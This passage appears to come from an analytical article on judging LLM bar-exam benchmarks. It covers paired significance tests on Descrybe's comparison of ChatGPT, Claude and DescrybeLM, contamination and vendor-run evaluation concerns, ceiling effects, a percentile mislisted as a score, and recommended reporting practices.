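| Gemini 3 Pro | 184 | 92.0% | 87–95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 177 | 88.5% | 83–92% |

Katz and colleagues tested GPT-4 on an NCBE exam with the same name as the one ChatGPT 5.2 took. If the questions were also the same, ChatGPT 5.2 scored 18 points higher, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, the questions have also had more time to enter the newer model's training data.

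ChatGPT made 13 errors and Claude made 23. Treated as independent samples, the gap of five points has a standard error of

√(0.935 × 0.065/200 + 0.885 × 0.115/200) ≈ 2.85 points,

so *z* is about 1.75, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But the models answered the same questions, and the result of a paired test depends on how many they both missed. Descrybe doesn't give that number in its announcement. It does state that at least one of the three general models missed 40 questions, that two or more missed 11, and that all three missed one. ChatGPT and Claude must therefore have shared between one and 11 errors.

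| Errors in common | Only Claude wrong | Only ChatGPT wrong | Exact probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 12 | 12% |
| 4 | 19 | 9 | 9% |
| 8 | 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 11 | 12 | 2 | 1% |

The gap between ChatGPT and Claude is significant only if they shared at least eight errors. If the three pairs of models shared errors about equally, ChatGPT and Claude had four or five in common, which would be too few for significance. Anyone with the full scoring log could check the number quickly. LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) reports that Descrybe published such a log, covering all 800 answers, with its methodology.

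The same counts cast doubt on Descrybe's conclusion that checking one general model against another is unreliable. The company describes the errors as largely non-overlapping, but the three pairs of models shared 13 errors in total, compared with about four if errors were independent. Hard questions therefore tended to be hard for more than one model. When all three models agreed on an answer, they were right on at least 160 of 161 questions, so cross-checking would have worked well on those. A lawyer would still have had to research the 40 or so questions on which the models disagreed.

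DescrybeLM's lead over ChatGPT is very unlikely to be due to chance. DescrybeLM made no errors, so the total scores are enough to establish, without question-level data, that it correctly answered all 13 questions ChatGPT got wrong. If the two were equally good, a 13–0 split in either direction would occur about twice in 10,000 tests.

However, a significance test cannot rule out an unfair comparison. The team that built DescrybeLM ran the whole evaluation and ran each question only once. According to LawNext, Descrybe acknowledges that some or all of the questions may have been in any system's training data, including its own. Descrybe had also fine-tuned DescrybeLM on a different NCBE product. That may be fair preparation, but the other models did not get the same training immediately before the test.

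Descrybe also scored the quality of the reasoning. A human expert wrote the marking guide in advance, and GPT-5.2, which is from the same family as one of the competitors, judged anonymous answers. DescrybeLM scored 99.7% and ChatGPT 93.4%. These scores are less informative than the error counts because nobody outside the company is known to have checked the judge's marks.

Descrybe's marketing piece *Give your AI a legal research engine* attributes the result to DescrybeLM's grounding in verified primary law (statutes and court decisions). The benchmark doesn't isolate that cause, because DescrybeLM may also differ from its competitors in its underlying model, fine-tuning and instructions. No system had access to the external web, but if DescrybeLM could consult Descrybe's own legal database, it had a tool that the others lacked. The best control would be DescrybeLM with the database switched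 off. Descrybe's *Media mentions* states that the company has used OpenAI technology from the beginning. If DescrybeLM runs on an OpenAI model, testing that model alone would also be informative.

### Ceilings and borders

As scores approach 100%, the same gap in percentage points represents a larger difference in performance. Claude's 88.5% is five points below ChatGPT's 93.5%, but Claude made 77% more errors. ChatGPT gave 14.4 right answers for every wrong one, and Claude gave 7.7. ChatGPT's odds of answering correctly were therefore about 1.9 times Claude's, which is also the ratio between the odds for scores of 65% and 50%.

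Models that score near 100% also make too few errors to compare reliably. If one model makes no errors, the other must miss at least six questions for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact paired test, because five misses give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. Six errors are 3% of a 200-item MBE but 7.5% of one of Brazil's 80-item papers, where Gemini 3 Flash has already reached about 98%. A single Brazilian paper therefore could not separate a model with a perfect score from one that scored 94%.

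Comparing scores from different countries introduces several other differences at once. *LegalScope* reports average scores across all models of 82.5 on UK questions, 74.0 on US questions, 65.7 on Australian questions and 60.2 on Chinese questions. The UK and Australian questions are both in English and come from related legal systems, yet their scores are 17 points apart, three times the gap between the Australian and Chinese scores. Language may therefore not be the main reason for the low Chinese score. The questions come from different kinds of sources and vary in format, which probably explains much of the variation.

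In the Swiss law-school questions that Fan and colleagues used, smaller models were weaker in German, and some mixed languages or wrote nonsense. A small model's low score on a German-language exam may therefore reflect its command of German as well as its knowledge of law. Comparing two countries' published scores cannot separate the two, but a team could do so by giving the same models the same questions in two languages, with a lawyer checking that the translation keeps the legal meaning.

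### A percentile listed as a score

Some comparisons fail because the numbers measure different things. The *Uniform Bar Exam* leaderboard on LLM Stats lists only GPT-4, with a score of 0.900 out of 1. The page cites the paper by Katz and colleagues, but that paper reports an overall score of 297 out of 400, or 0.743, and an accuracy of 0.757 on the multiple-choice half. The 0.900 is apparently GPT-4's claimed percentile, around the 90th, entered as if it were a share of the available points.

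The error would matter more if the page added other models. If it listed ChatGPT 5.2's MBE accuracy of 0.935, GPT-4 would appear to be 3.5 points behind, when the gap in accuracy is about 18 points. If the page converted the better estimate of GPT-4's percentile in the same way, it would show 0.62, and GPT-4 would appear to be 31 points behind.

*AI and the Bar Exam*, Oranje's article in the bar examiners' own magazine, mislabels the 90th percentile as GPT-4's result on the MBE. OpenAI claimed that percentile for the whole bar exam.

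### What to publish

Miller recommends that teams publish the number of questions and the standard error of each score, and for each pair of models the difference, its standard error and the correlation. A useful comparison on a bar exam also needs:

- the exact exam paper and date, with a list of any questions left out;
- each model's full version name, reasoning setting, length limit and tools, and the date of the test;
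- the complete prompt, how many others the team tried, and which questions it used to choose among them;
- the number of runs, and whether the score is an average, the best run or a vote;
- the marking rule, the share of unreadable replies and the name of any LLM judge;
- each model's result on every question, which a team can publish by question number even if copyright prevents it from releasing the text;
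- what the team knows about each model's exposure to the questions, including its training cutoff and any fine-tuning on exam material;
- who ran the test, and whether they sell one of the systems in it.
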